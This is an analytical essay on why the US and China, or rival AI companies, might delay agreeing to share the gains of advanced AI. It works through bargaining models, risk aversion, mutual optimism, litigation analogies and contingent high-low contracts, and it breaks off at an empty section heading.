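# Mutual optimism and strategic delay in agreeing to share the benefits of advanced AI

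## What a benefit-sharing agreement is and why waiting looks costly

Advanced AI may bring very large economic and military gains, and most of them may go to whichever country or company builds the most capable systems first. In a benefit-sharing agreement, the parties promise, before anyone knows who will win the race, to divide those gains. The United States and China might promise each other a fixed share of future resources, or AI companies might each promise to give away part of any enormous profit. The agreement works much like insurance, since each party gives up some of its gains if it wins and in return gets something if it loses.

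Parties to an AI race have to agree to share the benefits early, just as a homeowner has to buy insurance before a fire. The early window is the period in which no party is sure enough of winning to refuse every division. It closes when one party gains a decisive lead, an advantage large enough to let it take most of the gains without anyone else's consent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for using this window because a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more to the US or to China than a 20% chance of controlling everything, so both could agree to bind themselves in advance. Once one side has built superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), it has no incentive left to share.

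Even so, the parties may delay until the chance to agree has passed. Each may expect to win, or expect future events to persuade the other. Each may also want to learn more before committing, or hold out for better terms. Whether these are good reasons to wait depends on how much the parties lose by waiting, and a simple bargaining model offers a first way to assess this.

### Who would sign, and what they would share

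*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis, 2025) uses "benefit sharing" for any effort to widen international access to what AI produces. It distinguishes between sharing the inputs to AI development (computing power, data, expertise), access to finished systems (for instance, through subsidies or lower prices in poorer countries) and financial proceeds, perhaps through a global fund that holds shares in AI companies and pays dividends. A rich country could provide all of this as aid, long after the race to develop advanced AI is over. A benefit-sharing agreement is narrower, because the parties commit to sharing while each could still end up as the giver or the receiver. They could also share influence. In a forum comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026), OscarD suggests that the US and China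 build one joint superintelligence and give each country some weight in its decisions. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) disputes the term itself, objecting that "sharing" can amount to dependency and that earlier schemes for genetic resources and outer space rarely corrected imbalances of power.

Most proposals for states centre on the US and China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sketches a scenario in which an American company automates nearly all remote work, China threatens war, and the two governments agree to slower, monitored development. China might then receive the previous generation of models or a direct payment funded by American growth. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario offered as a recommendation, has the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040, and *AI 2027's author returns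 with a plan to change the ending* lists distributing AI's benefits among the plan's aims. Other proposals include more countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats shared technology as a way to attract states that are not at the frontier into a safety treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership with allies and companies, listing shared costs as an advantage and the duty to share access and benefits as a disadvantage. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* considers a joint project more likely than a purely American one to lead to a formal benefit-sharing agreement. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their resources so that they need not choose between depending on the leaders and falling behind them.

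The best-known proposal for companies is the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues put forward in 2020. Under it, AI developers commit in advance to donating a large part of any extremely high profits to good causes. Signing costs little at the time, because most signatories will probably never owe anything. Basu proposes a public version in *Why a universal basic income is not enough*, in which ordinary people would hold a "universal basic share" of profits. He warns that a country that adopted it alone could suffer ruinous capital flight, a risk that also explains why countries would want an agreement.

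### The bargain in numbers

The research organisation Forethought worked out the argument for signing early in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The paper's main example has two powers, the US and China. If they make no deal, exactly one of them gains a decisive lead and ends up with 10,000 units of resources, while the other is left with 1. Both sides agree that the US wins with probability p and China with probability 1 - p.

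How much each side values the race depends on how it values resources. The paper assumes that each power's utility (the measure of how much it values an outcome) is the base-10 logarithm of the resources it holds. One unit has a utility of 0, 100 units a utility of 2, and 10,000 units a utility of 4, so going from 1 unit to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 10,000. This makes both powers risk-averse, meaning they prefer a sure amount to a gamble that yields the same amount on average.

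A party's disagreement payoff is what it expects to get, by its own beliefs, if no agreement is made. For the US this is a utility of 4 with probability p and of 0 otherwise, or 4p. For China it is 4(1 - p). The certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount that a party values as highly as the gamble. To find it for the US, look for the number of units x whose logarithm equals 4p:

log10(x) = 4p, so x = 10^(4p).

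The same step gives China a certainty equivalent of 10^(4(1 - p)). At even odds, each side's certainty equivalent is 10^2, or 100 units. The race yields each side about 5,000 units on average, but each would accept any guaranteed amount above 100 instead, because a party that values resources this way strongly dislikes an even chance of getting almost everything or almost nothing.

The contract zone is the set of divisions that every party prefers to its disagreement payoff. At even odds it contains every split that gives each side more than 100 of the 10,000 units, so the American share can lie anywhere between 1% and 99%. The surplus is what remains of the total after each party has received its certainty equivalent:

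Surplus = 10,000 - 10^(4p) - 10^(4(1 - p)).

At p = 0.5 that is 10,000 - 100 - 100 = 9,800 units. As the odds move away from even, the favourite's certainty equivalent rises steeply, while the underdog's can fall only slightly.

| Chance that the US wins (p) | US certainty equivalent | China's certainty equivalent | Surplus | Smallest share the US accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 1% |
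| 0.80 | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 | 16% |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 | 40% |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 2 | 3,689 | 63% |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1 | 879 | 91% |

An equal split is acceptable to both powers when p is between about 0.08 and 0.92. Even at 0.99 a deal is possible, though almost entirely on American terms. So if the two sides agree on the odds, a lead alone does not rule out a deal unless it is practically certain to be decisive.

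### Why the expected surplus shrinks

Nothing so far implies that the parties should hurry. At p = 0.8, China might hope that the odds will move back towards even and that it will then be offered a better deal. The paper answers this by combining a fact about beliefs with a fact about the shape of the surplus.

Rational beliefs have no predictable drift. Suppose both sides put the American chance at 0.8 today and expected to put it at 0.85, on average, next year. They would then already have reason to put it at 0.85 today. News can push p up or down, but the average of tomorrow's possible values must equal today's value. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

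The surplus is concave in p. Plotted against p, it forms an arch that peaks at even odds and gets steeper toward either end. (Its second derivative is -16 · ln²(10) · (10^(4p) + 10^(4(1 - p))), which is negative for every p.) From any starting point, a shift in p away from even odds therefore lowers the surplus by more than an equal shift toward even odds raises it.

Suppose the odds start even and one period of news will move p to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chance. The average p is still 0.5, but the expected surplus falls from 9,800 units to about 8,409, because the surplus is the same at 0.8 and 0.2. Waiting also lowers the expected surplus when the odds start uneven, though this is less obvious. If p is 0.8 and the news is equally likely to move it to 0.9 or 0.7, the surplus becomes either 6,016 or 9,353. That averages 7,685, which is 724 less than the 8,409 available now. The swing back towards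 even odds that China hopes for may well happen, but a move to 0.9 would reduce the surplus by more than a move to 0.7 would increase it.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* concludes from this that delay is harmful from any starting point and that both powers should prefer to make a deal as early as they can.

### Why the leader may hold out, and what early signing is really worth

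One side can be keener than the other to sign, even though waiting shrinks the surplus. In an exchange under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a co-writer of the scenario comments that the side falling behind will generally have more reason to want a deal than the leader. The Forethought model gives the same result if each side receives its certainty equivalent plus half of the surplus, regardless of when they sign. At p = 0.8, the US gets 5,789 units and China 4,211. If they wait for the news, the US will get 6,989 if p rises to 0.9 or 5,308 if it falls to 0.7, an average of 6,148. On average, waiting therefore gives the US 359 more units and China 359 fewer.

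As a remedy, the paper proposes a side payment in which China offers the US a larger share today, enough to make up for the better terms the US would expect later. The proposal relies on the Coase theorem, the idea that parties who can bargain freely and at no cost will capture any available joint gain. The paper argues that the surplus lost by waiting can fund the payment.

This last step is wrong as stated, because waiting destroys no resources in the model. The two powers divide 10,000 units whether they sign today or after the news. The 724 units lost from the average surplus are added to the average certainty equivalents, which rise from 1,585 to 2,306 for the US and from 6 to 9 for China. But averaging certainty equivalents treats a coin toss between 3,981 and 631 units as worth the midpoint, and a risk-averse power values it at less. The comparison should be made in utility, and the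 utility of racing is linear in p. For the US it is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 before the news and either 3.6 or 2.8 afterward, which still averages 3.2, so waiting does not improve the option to race. In expected units, the US gains 359 from waiting and China loses 359, so there is no joint gain to compensate China with.

The conclusion still holds, but for a different reason. Waiting exposes both powers to risk about the terms of the later deal, and both dislike risk. With logarithmic utility, the US values a coin toss between 6,989 and 5,308 units as highly as a sure 6,091. China faces a toss between 3,011 and 4,692 units, which it values at 3,759. Together these values come to 9,850, which is 150 less than the 10,000 units to be shared. Any deal today that gives the US between 6,091 and 6,241 units therefore makes both sides better off than waiting would. The US has a reason to refuse 5,789 units,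 but China can offer it roughly 300 to 450 more to sign and still do better than by waiting.

The same reasoning applies to any rule the parties might use to divide the gains later. An agreement today could guarantee each side its average share under that rule. These averages add up to the total because both sides use the same odds, and each side prefers its guaranteed average to the uncertain share because both are risk-averse.

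How strongly the leader wants to hold out depends on the rule for dividing the benefits. Economists often assume the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains in utility. At p = 0.8, it gives the US about 7,850 units, while waiting for the news is worth about as much to it as a guaranteed 7,800, so the US would sign at once without any extra payment. The leader's motive for delay comes from a rule under which its share grows faster and faster as its lead grows, and it is unclear which rule two governments would follow.

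The correction also reduces the estimated loss from delay. Starting from p = 0.8, one period of delay loses 150 units, or 1.5% of the total, when measured by utility, compared with 724 units when measured by the surplus. At even odds, with the surplus split equally, each side loses only about 63 of its 5,000 units by waiting for p to move to 0.8 or 0.2. If they never sign, each side gives up a guaranteed 5,000 units for a gamble worth 100 units to it. Nearly all the danger of waiting comes from the chance that the parties never reach a deal, which the model leaves out by assuming they can always sign in the next period.

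### What "sign as early as possible" assumes

The advice depends first on both sides agreeing on the odds of winning, because the averages in the argument above add up to the total only if both sides compute them with the same p. If each power rates its own chance of winning higher than the other power does, the averages add up to more than the total.

Risk aversion and its degree matter just as much. A risk-neutral power values a gamble at its average, so at even odds each side would demand 5,000.5 units, and no division of 10,000 could satisfy both. If utility is the square root of resources, a milder form of risk aversion, the surplus at even odds is about 4,900 units, half the surplus under logarithmic utility. Logarithmic utility seems reasonable for a government that mostly wants its country to survive and prosper. It is a worse fit for leaders who want dominance for its own sake, or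 for people with large moral projects. The paper notes that someone with impartial aims may value resources more linearly.

The model also assumes that the total benefit is fixed. Racing does not reduce it, and no race can end in a catastrophe that leaves nothing to divide. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) drops that assumption and reaches a different view of timing. In its model, which builds on earlier work by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each company chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its system causes no disaster. A higher level slows the company down. The company with the highest capability minus safety wins. How much a loser suffers from a rival's victory depends on its "enmity", which measures how bad losing to a rival is compared with a disaster.

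An example with illustrative numbers shows how the clause works. Suppose every company knows that the leader is ahead by 0.2, and losing is 80% as bad as a disaster. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. It wins, but has a 75% chance of losing the prize in a disaster, so its expected payoff is 0.25, where a safe victory is worth 1 and a disaster 0. Now suppose all companies have pledged 80% of the prize to causes they value 80% as much as their own profit. A safe victory is then worth 0.84 and a safe defeat 0.68. Because winning is worth only 0.16 more than losing, the leader chooses full safety. Its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.84, and the loser's from 0.05 to 0.68.

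The leader in this example signs even though it knows it will win, which a leader in the Forethought model would never do. Bova and colleagues compare clauses that companies adopt before a leader emerges with clauses adopted after everyone's capabilities are public. They find that the set of clauses worth joining is often larger in the later case. This result does not depend on risk aversion, because the companies in the model maximise expected payoff. It does require that a disaster would hit every company alike and that the companies believe in the danger. Where both conditions hold, an agreement may still be possible well after the leader is known.

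Side payments also have no transaction costs in the Forethought model, so China can transfer 300 units without loss. Real concessions may be hard to divide, such as control over a military technology, and each side has to persuade a domestic audience to accept them. More signatories make the problem worse, since any one of them can threaten to hold out and coordination gets harder as their number grows.

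The model also assumes that the winner will keep its promise, although a decisive lead would let the winner break it. It further assumes that both sides already know what they want from the future, so neither will later regret having signed before it understood the stakes.

If all these assumptions hold, two rational powers sign on the first day, whoever is ahead. If they delay, at least one assumption has failed, and an explanation of the delay has to identify which. Even a small failure may be enough. When waiting one period forfeits only one or two per cent of the gains, a modest motive for delay can outweigh that loss, and the same motive can recur each period until one side has a decisive lead.

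## How mutual optimism removes room for a deal

Two powers that dislike risk and agree on their odds of winning a race can nearly always find a division of the gains that both prefer to racing. But rivals often disagree about the odds. If the US and China each think they will probably win, each will want at least the share it expects to get by racing, and those shares may add up to more than the total.

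### What counts as mutual optimism

Parties are mutually optimistic when their probabilities of their own victory add up to more than one. For two parties, A and B, the excess is

y = pA + pB - 1.

If the US gives itself a 70% chance and China gives itself 60%, y is 0.3. Yildiz (2010) explains in *Bargaining with Optimism* that y measures how much each side overrates its chances in the other's view. China thinks the US has a 40% chance, so it believes the US is overconfident by 30 points. The US thinks China has a 30% chance, so it believes China is overconfident by the same amount.

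High confidence on one side is not enough to create mutual optimism. If the US puts its chance of winning at 90% and China agrees that its own is 10%, y is zero. With more than two parties, mutual optimism can arise even if none of them thinks it will probably win. If five AI companies each give themselves a 30% chance, together they claim 150% of the prize.

Optimism about the size of the gains does not in itself make the two powers' demands incompatible. If both come to expect 20,000 units of resources instead of 10,000, a risk-neutral power that estimates its own chance at 60% still wants 60% of the total. Bluffing also leaves room for a deal. If a government claims a 70% chance while privately believing 50%, acceptable divisions do exist, though its tactics may keep the two sides from reaching one.

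A wish to dominate could lead a power to refuse every share even when both sides agree on the odds, and this is hard to distinguish from optimism. Dickinson, in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, points out that the lowest offer a bargainer will accept could reflect either optimism or a taste for risk. For example, a risk-neutral power that gives itself a 71% chance of winning the race will refuse anything below about 7,100 of 10,000 units of resources. So will a power that gives itself only a 50% chance but values resources by their square, so that having everything is worth four times as much to it as having half. Evidence about the race might lead the first power to accept less, but it would not change the second power's demand if both sides already agreed that the odds were even.

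### The argument from the courtroom

In 1932, Hicks used excessive optimism to explain costly delays in bargaining. From the 1970s, Landes, Posner, Gould and Shavell applied the idea to lawsuits, to explain why two sides might go to trial, which costs them both money, instead of settling for the amount they expect the court to award.

Suppose a plaintiff sues for $1 million and each side would spend $50,000 on a trial. The plaintiff thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, so it expects $700,000 minus its costs and will not settle for less than $650,000. The defendant thinks the plaintiff has only a 40% chance, so it expects to lose $400,000 plus its costs. It will pay at most $450,000, so no settlement satisfies both sides.

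In general, let p1 be the plaintiff's probability that the plaintiff wins, p2 the defendant's probability of the same event, J the judgment, and c1 and c2 the two sides' legal costs. If both are risk-neutral, the plaintiff accepts no less than p1 × J - c1 and the defendant pays no more than p2 × J + c2. The contract zone is therefore empty when

p1 - p2 > (c1 + c2) / J.

In the example, the gap between the probabilities is 0.3, and the costs are only 0.1 of the judgment. *The Effects of Fee Shifting on the Settlement Rate* describes the extreme case, in which each side is certain it will win. By the formula, they would then settle only if legal costs were at least as large as the judgment.

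Posner (1973), in *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration*, states the condition using the probability each side assigns to its own victory. For the defendant, this probability is 1 - p2, so the gap p1 - p2 equals y. He also subtracts the cost of negotiating a settlement from the cost of a trial, because settling saves only the difference.

Higher stakes make a trial more likely in this model. If the judgment in the example were $10 million and the costs stayed the same, a gap of just over one percentage point would rule out a settlement, compared with ten points at $1 million. Posner cites some evidence that larger claims go to court more often, though he notes that parties also spend more on litigation when more is at stake, which partly offsets the effect. Landes (1974) reaches a similar result for criminal cases in *An Economic Analysis of the Courts*. Trials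 become more likely when the prosecutor thinks a conviction is more probable than the defendant does, and generally more likely still when the crime carries a heavier sentence.

### The same condition in a race

An AI race between two risk-neutral parties has the same structure. Let V be the prize, which goes entirely to the winner, and let cA and cB be the costs that each party would save by not racing. Party A will accept no less than pA × V - cA, and party B no less than pB × V - cB. Together these demands exceed the prize when

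y × V > cA + cB.

If the prize is 10,000 units and racing costs the parties 500 between them, any y above 0.05 rules out a deal. Two parties that each put their chances of winning at 53% would be too optimistic to agree (y = 0.06). For risk-neutral parties, the enormous potential gains from AI that supporters of benefit sharing often stress make an agreement harder to reach, unless the costs of racing are enormous too.

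One such cost could be the destruction of the prize. Suppose both sides believe there is a probability q that racing ends in a disaster that leaves nothing to divide, and that pA and pB are their chances of victory if no disaster occurs. Leaving other costs aside, A now expects (1 - q) × pA × V from the race and B expects (1 - q) × pB × V. The contract zone is empty when

(1 - q)(1 + y) > 1.

If each side gives itself a 70% chance of winning, y is 0.4 and a perceived risk of disaster above about 29% restores room for a deal. At 60% each, a risk of 17% is enough. These figures assume a disaster is no worse than losing the race. If both sides see it as a loss as large as the prize, the risk needed at 70% confidence falls to about 12%.

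The danger has less effect if only one side believes in it. If each side is 70% confident of winning, the worried side would have to put the risk above 57% before it lowered its demand enough to accommodate the other's. A party may also think that the danger comes mainly from its rival's carelessness, and the prospect of disaster could then make it more eager to win.

The calculation also assumes that signing ends the race. A benefit-sharing agreement may not end it, because the parties promise only to divide the gains. If they would race just as hard after signing, they face the same costs and the same q either way, so neither affects the comparison. Two risk-neutral parties will then be unable to agree on any fixed division if y is above zero. The parties can be more optimistic and still reach a deal if the agreement also slows the race, or if it makes winning matter less and so gives them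 less reason to cut corners.

### How much optimism risk aversion can absorb

Risk aversion gives the parties another reason to sign. To see how much it helps, take the payoffs from Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, in which the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser 1, and let each power hold its own view of the odds. A power accepts a guaranteed 5,000 units if

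u(5,000) ≥ p × u(10,000) + (1 - p) × u(1),

where p is its confidence in its own victory and u is its utility. The limits that follow are arithmetic on the paper's payoffs, not findings of the paper.

With linear utility, a power accepts an even split only if p is no more than about 50%. With square-root utility, the condition is 70.7 ≥ 100p + (1 - p), which holds for p up to about 70%. With logarithmic utility, it is 3.699 ≥ 4p, which holds for p up to about 92.5%. The table shows the least that each power would accept when both are equally confident. If they also have the same utility function, this minimum is the same for both, so a deal is possible only if it is no more than an even split of 5,000 units.

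| Each side's confidence | y | Linear utility | Square-root utility | Logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | just over 5,000 | 2,550 | 100 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 6,000 | 3,648 | 251 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 7,000 | 4,942 | 631 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 8,000 | 6,432 | 1,585 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 9,000 | 8,118 | 3,981 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 9,500 | 9,035 | 6,310 |

If utility is logarithmic, mutual optimism is a weak explanation for delay. Both powers could be 90% sure of victory, an extraordinary disagreement, and still prefer an even split to the race. If one were 95% sure and the other 80%, an even split would fail, but some other splits would work because the two powers' demands would total only 7,895 units.

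Much of this tolerance comes from how little the loser keeps, because with logarithmic utility the prospect of ending up with almost nothing dominates the decision. If the winner took 9,000 units and the loser kept 1,000, the limit for an even split would drop from 92.5% to about 73%.

A state's willingness to sign therefore depends on what it thinks would happen to it if it lost. A government that expects defeat to end its independence has reason to insure itself even when it is confident of winning. But if a government trusts its nuclear weapons to protect it whoever leads in AI, it may see defeat as a much smaller loss. The logarithmic curve with a floor of 1 unit would then overstate its willingness to sign.

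Companies are probably closer to the linear case. Investors can hold shares in every leading AI company, which already gives them some protection against picking the wrong winner, so they have little reason to pay for insurance against any one firm's defeat. Prescott, Spier and Yoon (2014), in *Trial and Settlement*, similarly assume that large insurers hold so many claims that they are roughly risk-neutral about each one. Founders and employees hold more concentrated stakes and may be more cautious, but a founder who wants to fund a vast project may value the last billion almost as much as the first. A modest amount of mutual optimism could therefore block a deal between companies that would go through between two risk-averse governments.

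### Why winner-take-all outcomes magnify optimism

*The Role of Judicial Discretion in Dispute Settlement* (Andreoni and Madoff, 2007) examines why disputes over American wills often go to trial. Fewer than 8% of other civil cases needed a court to resolve them, but 40% of disputed wills in one county's records went to trial. A judge must either uphold or reject a will, but can choose an amount in between in many other lawsuits. This makes a trial over a will riskier, so risk aversion would predict more settlements.

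Their explanation is that an all-or-nothing rule increases the effect of overconfidence. In their model, the judge rates the strength of the plaintiff's case from 0 to 1. Under judicial discretion, the plaintiff receives that fraction of the disputed sum. Under winner-take-all, the plaintiff receives everything if the rating is above one half and nothing otherwise.

Suppose each side thinks there is a 60% chance that the judge will land on its side of the halfway point, but has no view about how far past it. Under winner-take-all, each expects 60% of the money, so their expectations exceed the total by 20%. Under discretion, each expects only 55%, because many of its wins would be narrow, and the excess is 10%. For a settlement to be possible, their combined legal costs would have to reach 20% of the stakes under winner-take-all, and 10% under discretion.

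Andreoni and Madoff tested this with 40 pairs of students, who played a brother and sister in dispute over $400,000 of their mother's money. The pairs had 15 minutes to negotiate in an online chatroom and were paid according to the result. Half the pairs (10 of 20) settled when the judge could divide the sum, but only a quarter (5 of 20) did under winner-take-all, although overconfidence was similar in both groups. Andreoni and Madoff report the difference as significant beyond the 1% level. That looks too strong for these numbers, since a standard test that counts each pair once gives about a 10% probability of so large a gap by chance. The estimated effect is larger, at 28 to 47 percentage points, when the analysis accounts for how far each pair disagreed about the case.

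A race for a decisive lead is winner-take-all in the same way. If a power with slightly less capability instead received only slightly less of the gains, two risk-neutral powers with the same mistaken confidence would demand smaller shares. Anything that lets the runner-up keep a large share, such as technology that spreads quickly, should make agreement easier.

Risk aversion can reverse this result. Andreoni and Madoff assume risk-neutral litigants and acknowledge that risk aversion works against their hypothesis. With logarithmic utility and the 60% beliefs above, each power would demand at least 251 of 10,000 units if the winner took all, but about 4,226 if each power's share followed its capability. A deal is possible in both cases, but winner-take-all leaves far more surplus to divide. A winner-take-all race is therefore a greater obstacle to agreement between companies that can tolerate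 a gamble than between states that fear ruin.

### Why refusal is not a mistake by the parties' own beliefs

When the contract zone is empty, the parties fail to agree because no deal is acceptable to both. If two risk-neutral powers each believe they have a 70% chance of winning 10,000 units, each expects 7,000 from the race, and no division of 10,000 gives both that much. Yildiz notes that in this one-shot model, disagreement occurs only when it is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no available agreement would make one side better off by its own beliefs without making the other worse off.

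Mutual optimism can prevent a deal even when both sides know that disagreement is wasteful. Whatever a court awards, the litigants could have settled for that amount beforehand and saved their legal fees. But they cannot agree on the amount in advance, because the plaintiff expects it to be high and the defendant expects it to be low. Similarly, both powers in an AI race may accept that racing will waste resources, while each expects to win a better division of the benefits than it would have to accept today.

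A neutral observer with one set of odds would judge the outcome differently, since at most one of the powers can turn out to be right. The efficiency also covers only the two parties, and a disaster in the race could harm everyone else. Still, within the model, a skilled mediator cannot help by looking harder for an acceptable fixed split. The beliefs have to change, or the perceived cost of racing, or the type of contract. (Over several rounds of bargaining, delay can be wasteful even by the parties' own beliefs.)

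### Signing a bet instead of a fixed split

In 2004 a semitrailer truck hit a pickup driven by Delbert Sanders. The trucking side offered him $500,000 and he asked for $1.3 million, so the case went to trial. Before the verdict, the two sides agreed that Sanders would receive at least $300,000 and at most $1.5 million, whatever the jury decided. The jury awarded $5.25 million, so Sanders received $1.5 million. Prescott and colleagues call this a high-low agreement and found 246 of them in the records of one American insurer. The average low was about $44,000 and the average high about $161,000.

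Such an agreement lets two optimists bet on the result while limiting what either can lose. In Prescott and colleagues' model, the best gap between the high payment and the low one is

high - low = ln(plaintiff's odds / defendant's odds) / (aP + aD),

where the odds are each side's odds of a large award, and aP and aD measure how strongly the two sides dislike risk. If they agree on the odds, the logarithm is zero and they should settle for a fixed sum. The further apart their beliefs, the more they want to bet, and the more they dislike risk, the smaller the bet should be.

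Powers in an AI race could sign a similar contract, in which the shares depend on who wins. Suppose both have logarithmic utility and are 95% sure of victory. No fixed split can satisfy both, because each demands 6,310 units. But they could agree that the winner will keep 9,500 units and give the loser 500. Each values this contract as highly as a guaranteed 8,200 units, so both prefer it to an unrestricted race. Each can accept the contract without becoming less confident, as long as it thinks protection against an unlikely defeat is worth giving up 500 units.

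The idea applies well beyond lawsuits. Yıldız (2002), in *Bargaining over Risky Assets*, shows that two risk-averse parties with different beliefs can agree immediately if they can write contracts on every event they disagree about and share all their risks. On this view, the theories of Hicks, Landes and Posner depend on an unstated assumption that the parties cannot make side bets.

For risk-neutral powers, that assumption is nearly true. They gain nothing from the protection in a high-low agreement and would rather raise the stakes by having the loser pay the winner extra. Prescott and colleagues point out that optimistic, risk-neutral litigants would want to spread the possible awards as far apart as possible. But the loser of an AI race would have almost nothing left to pay with. The powers could stake what they own now, but in Forethought's example that is only 10 units each. If both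 are 70% confident, their combined demands exceed the prize by 4,000 units, while a bet of 10 units adds only 4 to what each expects to receive.

Bets can also create bad incentives. Posner discusses Gould's idea that two pessimistic litigants could go to court and each bet on their own defeat. He dismisses it because each would then have a reason to argue their case badly, and no court would enforce the contract. A high-low agreement doesn't give either side a reason to lose, since the winner still does better than the loser. But the trial still takes place, which in an AI race means the powers keep racing and risking disaster. Reducing the gap between victory and defeat might lead them to race less hard. Prescott and colleagues similarly argue that high-low agreements can discourage excessive spending on trials.

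The greatest difficulty is making the winner honor the deal. Litigants can usually rely on a court to enforce a high-low agreement, although the Civil Jury Project's *High Low Agreements* notes that most jurisdictions place some restrictions on these contracts. No court could compel a power with a decisive lead to do so. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* points out that reputation and sanctions, the usual reasons to keep a treaty, also lose their force at that point.

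How much this undermines the bet again depends on risk aversion. Suppose each power would keep its own promise but doubts that its rival would. With logarithmic utility, 95% confidence and a payment of 500 units, a power should sign if it thinks its rival is at least 16% likely to pay. With square-root utility, 80% confidence and a payment of 1,000 units, that threshold rises to about 67%. A risk-neutral power with the same 80% confidence and 1,000-unit payment would refuse even if its rival were certain to pay, because it would expect to give up 800 units on average and receive only 200.

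## Whether two rational parties can both expect to win

Suppose the US gives itself a 70% chance of winning the AI race, China gives itself 60%, and each then learns the other's figure. Each now has reason to wonder whether the other has a hidden strength. If both are rational, it seems they should revise their estimates until the disagreement disappears. Mutual optimism would then delay a deal only briefly. But this depends on their initial beliefs and on what each can infer from the other's behaviour.

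### Why a known disagreement should not last

The argument has three premises. First, the parties share a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. Second, each party revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Third, their estimates are common knowledge, which means that each party knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Aumann proved in 1976 that under these premises the two estimates must be equal.

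To see why, let E be the set of situations that remain possible once both estimates are common knowledge. The US groups together the situations in E that it cannot tell apart. In every group it puts its own chance of winning at 70%, because otherwise its estimate would not be common knowledge, so its average over E is 70%. China groups the situations differently but puts the American chance at 40% in every group, so its average over E is 40%. Both averages are the probability of an American victory within E, calculated from the same prior, so they cannot differ and at least one premise must be false.

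In 1982, Milgrom and Stokey applied similar reasoning to trade. If rational parties share a prior and have already made every trade they wanted, private information that arrives later cannot give them a reason to trade again. A party that receives an offer should ask what the other side knows. The same applies to a race between two risk-neutral powers that could divide 10,000 units of resources equally. If both turn down the even split, each is in effect betting its 5,000 units on victory and should ask why the other is willing to take the bet.

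### Two strong laboratories

Both theorems apply when the parties already know each other's beliefs. Before then, two rational parties with a common prior can easily both expect to win.

Take two AI laboratories, each of which is strong or weak with equal chance and knows only its own strength. A strong laboratory always beats a weak one, and laboratories of equal strength have even odds. A strong laboratory doesn't know which kind of rival it faces, so it puts its chance of winning at

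0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

By the same calculation, a weak laboratory gives itself 0.25. If both are strong, their probabilities add to 1.5, so y, the excess over one, is 0.5. Neither has made a mistake, since strong laboratories win three quarters of their races on average. If both are weak, y is -0.5, and if one is strong and the other weak, it is zero. Over the four equally likely pairings, y averages zero. This is true under any common prior, so private information can make rivals too optimistic in some cases only if it makes them too pessimistic in others.

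Suppose a mediator proposes an even split of 10,000 units, and racing costs each laboratory only a little. A weak laboratory expects about 2,500 from the race and accepts. A strong one expects about 7,500 and refuses. If both refuse, and each knows that only a strong laboratory would, each concludes that its rival is also strong. Each then lowers its estimated chance of winning to 50%, so even a small cost of racing makes the even split the better choice.

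With more levels of strength, the correction takes more steps. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) illustrates this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die, look only at their own result and decide whether to bet that it is higher. If both agree to play, the winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, and each pays a small fee. A 4 looks worth betting on, but Bob will not play with a 3 or less, so if he agrees to play, the best Alice can do with a 4 is tie. She should therefore play only with a 5 or 6. Bob reasons in the same way, which makes a 5 a losing roll as well. That leaves only sixes, and two players with sixes would tie and still pay the fee, so if both are fully rational, they never play.

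### How other reasons for refusing keep optimism alive

This correction requires a refusal to reveal strength. But a weak laboratory might also refuse, because its board distrusts the rival, its government forbids the deal or it sees no way to verify the terms. Let r be the fraction of weak laboratories that refuse. A strong laboratory that meets with a refusal then puts the chance that its rival is strong at 1/(1 + r), and its own chance of winning at (0.5 + r)/(1 + r). For two strong laboratories that have both refused, this gives

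y = r/(1 + r).

| Weak laboratories that refuse | A strong laboratory's confidence after a refusal | y between two strong laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 |
| A quarter | 60% | 0.20 |
| Half | 67% | 0.33 |
| All | 75% | 0.50 |

If a quarter of weak laboratories refuse a deal for unrelated reasons, two strong, risk-neutral laboratories will still find no split acceptable to both unless racing costs them a combined total of at least 20% of the prize.

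A weak laboratory may also refuse as a bluff. Suppose strong laboratories treat every refusal as proof of strength. A weak laboratory that accepts the even split will get 5,000 units from a weak rival but nothing from a strong one, which now knows it would win and has no reason to share, so it gets 2,500 on average. If it refuses, a strong rival will mistake it for an equal and settle for 5,000, and a weak rival will still split evenly, so bluffing doubles its average payoff to 5,000. But once every weak laboratory bluffs, a refusal no longer indicates strength, and strong laboratories go back to giving themselves a 75% chance of winning.

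A strong laboratory could try to prove its strength by showing its results to a rival. But a convincing demonstration might also help the rival catch up, so the laboratory has a reason to keep its best work secret. Two governments may also never discuss a specific division of the gains, so neither has an offer to refuse. In that case, neither learns anything from the other's silence, since both would be silent whatever they believed.

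### Whether the parties must share a prior

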